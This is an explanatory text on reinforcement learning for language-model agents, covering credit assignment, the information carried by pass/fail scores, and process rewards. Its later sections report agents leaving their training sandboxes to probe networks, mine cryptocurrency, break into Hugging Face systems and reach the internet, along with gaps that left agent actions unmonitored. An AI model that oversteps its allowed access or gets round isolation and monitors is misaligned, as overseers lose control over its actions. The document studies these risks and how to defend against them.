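Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent deletes the wrong file, restores it and then finishes the task, the update makes the deletion more likely, along with every other action in the attempt. Only a comparison across many attempts can show that the deletion didn't help. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the open-source agent ROME, describes an algorithm that assigns credit to stretches of interaction instead of individual tokens, which makes training on long tasks more stable.

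The same report cites earlier findings that generating attempts often takes about 70 percent of the time in this kind of training. To save time, ROME's developers let the model generate new attempts while the program is still calculating an update. Some attempts therefore come from a slightly older policy, and the system discards any that are more than a set number of versions out of date. As with the Car robot, the data for training these language models is slow to collect and soon goes out of date.

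### When almost every attempt fails

A pass/fail score carries little information if the result is nearly certain in advance. The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the score of one attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, this is

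$$0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.00144 \approx 0.011 .$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains any success is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6 percent. In the other 98.4 percent of groups, every score is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with both a success and a failure |
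|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 15% |

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the policy needs about 1,000 attempts for each success. Larger groups don't change this. A group of 64 has a 6.2 percent chance of containing a success, but it takes four times as many attempts as a group of 16.

The last row matters for reliability because a policy that already succeeds 99 percent of the time seldom fails, so it gets few examples of what to correct. A penalty for violations likewise has few examples to act on when violations are rare, as happened with the Car robot.

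### A million tokens for less than one bit

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the best-known version of this concern in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Ord compares the most a model could learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each correct token provides up to 16 bits of information early on, and perhaps 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may have to generate a whole episode before it receives a single pass/fail score.

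| Type of training | Tokens generated per score | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, early | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, later | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | more than 1 million | less than 0.000001 bits |

The last row is a rough estimate based on tests in which the evaluation group METR gave OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens for each task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens on each. An even chance of success is the best case. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, an agent would write about a billion tokens for each success.

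According to an undated essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, reinforcement learning would be at a disadvantage even if an answer were only one token long. When a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 percent, showing it that token provides about 10 bits of information. Telling it only whether its own guess was right provides 0.011 bits on average, almost 900 times less. In the essay's account, models also spend most of their training at low success rates, because going from 0.001 to 0.01 percent takes about as much computing as going from 1 to 10 percent. By that reasoning, pass/fail scores become informative only near the end of training.

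Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models very skilled in the areas developers choose to train, with less improvement elsewhere. By contrast, pretraining covers almost everything people have written about, so models acquired many abilities that nobody had planned.

### What the argument leaves out

These figures are upper limits on the information a score can give the model. They don't measure how much useful change that information can produce, and one bit can change many decisions. Suppose a model checks its work in half of its attempts, and succeeds 60 percent of the time when it checks and 40 percent when it doesn't. With about 216 pass/fail scores, this 20-point difference is three times its standard error. Those scores carry at most 216 bits, but the habit they reinforce can improve the model's work on thousands of other tasks.

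This works only because the model can already check its work. Pretraining provides such abilities and makes early successes much more likely. An untrained model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about $10^{100}$ attempts to produce one particular 20-token answer. If earlier training raises the success rate on a task from 0.1 to 10 percent, each attempt provides about 41 times as much information, and the share of groups that provide a learning signal rises from 1.6 to 81 percent.

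ROME's developers gave it this head start by training it on about 800 billion more tokens of code, reasoning and recorded agent behavior before reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning it on examples of good work. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) similarly recommends that developers with small training budgets start with supervised examples, and give partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Developers can also choose tasks that the model solves about half the time and make them harder as it improves.

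Partial credit and process rewards provide more information per episode. A process reward scores the steps as well as the result. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, scoring every step provides up to 10 bits instead of at most 1. Scoring steps also helps when every attempt fails, because an attempt that got seven steps right can still score above one that got three right. Ord accepts that a finer score could carry more information, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

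Good step-by-step scores are also hard to design. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay notes that developers have had trouble finding useful ones for language models. An agent may also learn to collect partial credit without finishing the task, as PPO did with the simulated spacecraft. Verma recommends making the other rewards depend on a correct final answer if the model starts to exploit them. Applied strictly, this rule would remove the extra information from failed attempts, where the agent needs it most.

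The essay's other reply is that reinforcement learning provides more valuable information than pretraining. Much of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with completing tasks, and written instructions seldom show how to notice and correct one's own mistakes. Ord similarly concedes that a pass/fail score is nearly always relevant to the task, while much text on the internet has little value.

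Better algorithms can also get more from the same amount of compute. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI responds to Ord's related argument that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns. It notes that the public evidence is thin and cites a study in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each proportional increase in compute.

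Ord's comparison shows how much an agent may do before it receives any feedback, but not that reinforcement learning on language models must fail or stay narrow. An agent that writes a million tokens on one task may run hundreds of commands. If the only score comes at the end, a dangerous command early in the episode can't affect the policy until all the later ones have run.

### Unauthorized actions during training

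Agents usually train in what OpenAI calls sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. Each task can have its own sandbox, so an agent that damages its files doesn't affect anything else. In recent incidents, agents have acted outside their sandboxes during training.

In December 2025, ROME's developers reported in *Let It Flow* that their agent had taken unauthorized actions during reinforcement learning, including probing an internal network and using their company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were not part of any task or needed to complete one.

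The developers learned of the problem from a firewall's security alerts, which they later matched to particular training episodes. The training curves had not revealed the problem. Such curves usually track reward, and an agent can complete its task while also doing something else. The developers describe the actions as side effects of reinforcement learning. The timing fits that explanation, but the alerts and logs alone can't show whether reinforcement learning created the tendency or gave an existing one more opportunities to appear.

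OpenAI has more direct evidence that a reward strengthened such behavior. During an evaluation in July 2026, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed the training of the main model involved and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during one training run and that the model had sometimes earned reward for it.

The probing was most common when the tools the agent was supposed to use were missing or broken. This is dangerous because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when the rest of the group fails. Suppose a fault makes a task impossible by permitted means, and in a group of 16 attempts, 15 stay within bounds and fail while one goes out of bounds and succeeds. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, nearly four times the advantage of a success when half the group succeeds. The update then makes every action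 in that attempt more probable, including the unauthorized ones. The numbers would differ with another algorithm, but any method that rewards only the result can reinforce a forbidden way of getting it.

Removing faulty tasks would help, though OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI considers these tasks a significant factor in the agents' probing. Cheating is also hard to define, because users sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

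These cases show that agents can act unsafely during training, but not that sample inefficiency was the cause. Faulty tasks, rewards for the wrong behavior and gaps in isolation are more direct explanations. A method that learned from fewer episodes might have learned the same behavior sooner. To measure the effect of sample efficiency, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tasks with two methods that need different amounts of data, then count the unauthorized actions in each run.

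Longer training gives the agent more opportunities to act unsafely. The exposure sum for the Car robot was based on the assumption that the rate of unsafe actions would fall as the agent learned. When the reward favors the unsafe action, the rate rises instead, and each episode is more dangerous than the last.

### Why a correct penalty isn't enough

On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said the reward had "already correctly penalised this behaviour," according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

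As with the Car robot's hazards, a penalty changes the policy only after the agent has received it, so even a perfectly designed penalty can't prevent the first violation.

The penalty could make the deployed policy safer, because enough updates could produce a final policy that no longer tries to get around its restrictions. Safety during training depends on what every earlier policy was able to do. Here, an intermediate policy reached the internet even though the reward favored the right behavior. OpenAI has said it will not resume training that model, so the run will never produce the safer final policy the penalty was meant to encourage.

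In the earlier run, where OpenAI found that unauthorized probing had earned reward, safety suffered both during training and in the deployed policy. Correcting the reward would improve the final policy, but the agent could still do harm until it had learned from the correction. Supervised examples can teach an agent about some dangers without it first causing an incident, but only those that someone has thought to include. ROME's developers responded to their incident by creating tasks with hidden security problems, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

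Safeguards built for deployment may also be absent during training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during a security evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A low rate in the finished product is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low in a research environment without those protections.

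Monitoring can limit the harm, but only if someone acts on the alerts quickly. In September, OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on October 1, after strengthening its isolation and its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs.

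### Training only in isolated copies

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can still practice with browsers and other tools. They can communicate only with authorized agents.

Training a language-model agent on a copy of a software system is like training a robot in a simulator. If an agent learning to manage a company's files deletes a thousand of them, the developers can restore the copy and start the next episode. For some software tasks, copies work better than simulators do for robots, because a program and its tests can be copied exactly, while a simulated floor only approximates a real one.

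The more episodes a training run has, the more reliable its isolation must be. If a barrier fails in one episode out of 10,000, the agent will get past it about 100 times in a million episodes. Two independent barriers with the same failure rate would fail together in one episode out of 100 million, so the chance of an escape during the million-episode run would be about 1 percent. Ten times as many episodes would raise that chance to about 10 percent. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented it.

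The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently and at a constant rate, but one software flaw could defeat both barriers. A capable agent may also search for weaknesses, and if it earns reward for finding one, the failure rate will rise during training. Even the Atari agent, which was far less capable, eventually found a gap in its Blocker.

OpenAI tested its new barriers by instructing teams of agents to break out. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and says it found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected by its monitors, though such tests can't prove that no flaws remain. It has since made them part of the safety case for each decision to train, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*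 (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

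Complete physical separation would be more secure but expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said research teams would have to work at data centers around the world and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

A copy can also leave out what the agent most needs to learn. Stored web pages go out of date, and they can't show how a real person would respond to an email or a mistaken order. ROME's developers built a practice online store from real product catalogs and used language models to simulate users in some of their tasks. As with the simulated pedestrians in the hospital corridor, an agent may learn to exploit patterns in the simulated users' responses, then behave badly with real people.

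Isolation alone also does not make the final policy safe. An agent that can delete files in a copy without penalty may learn that deleting files is harmless. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists containment during research separately from testing and monitoring once a model is in use. If a developer continues to train an agent on its work for customers, the new episodes take place outside the copy, and an action the agent tries for the first time can affect someone's actual files or money.
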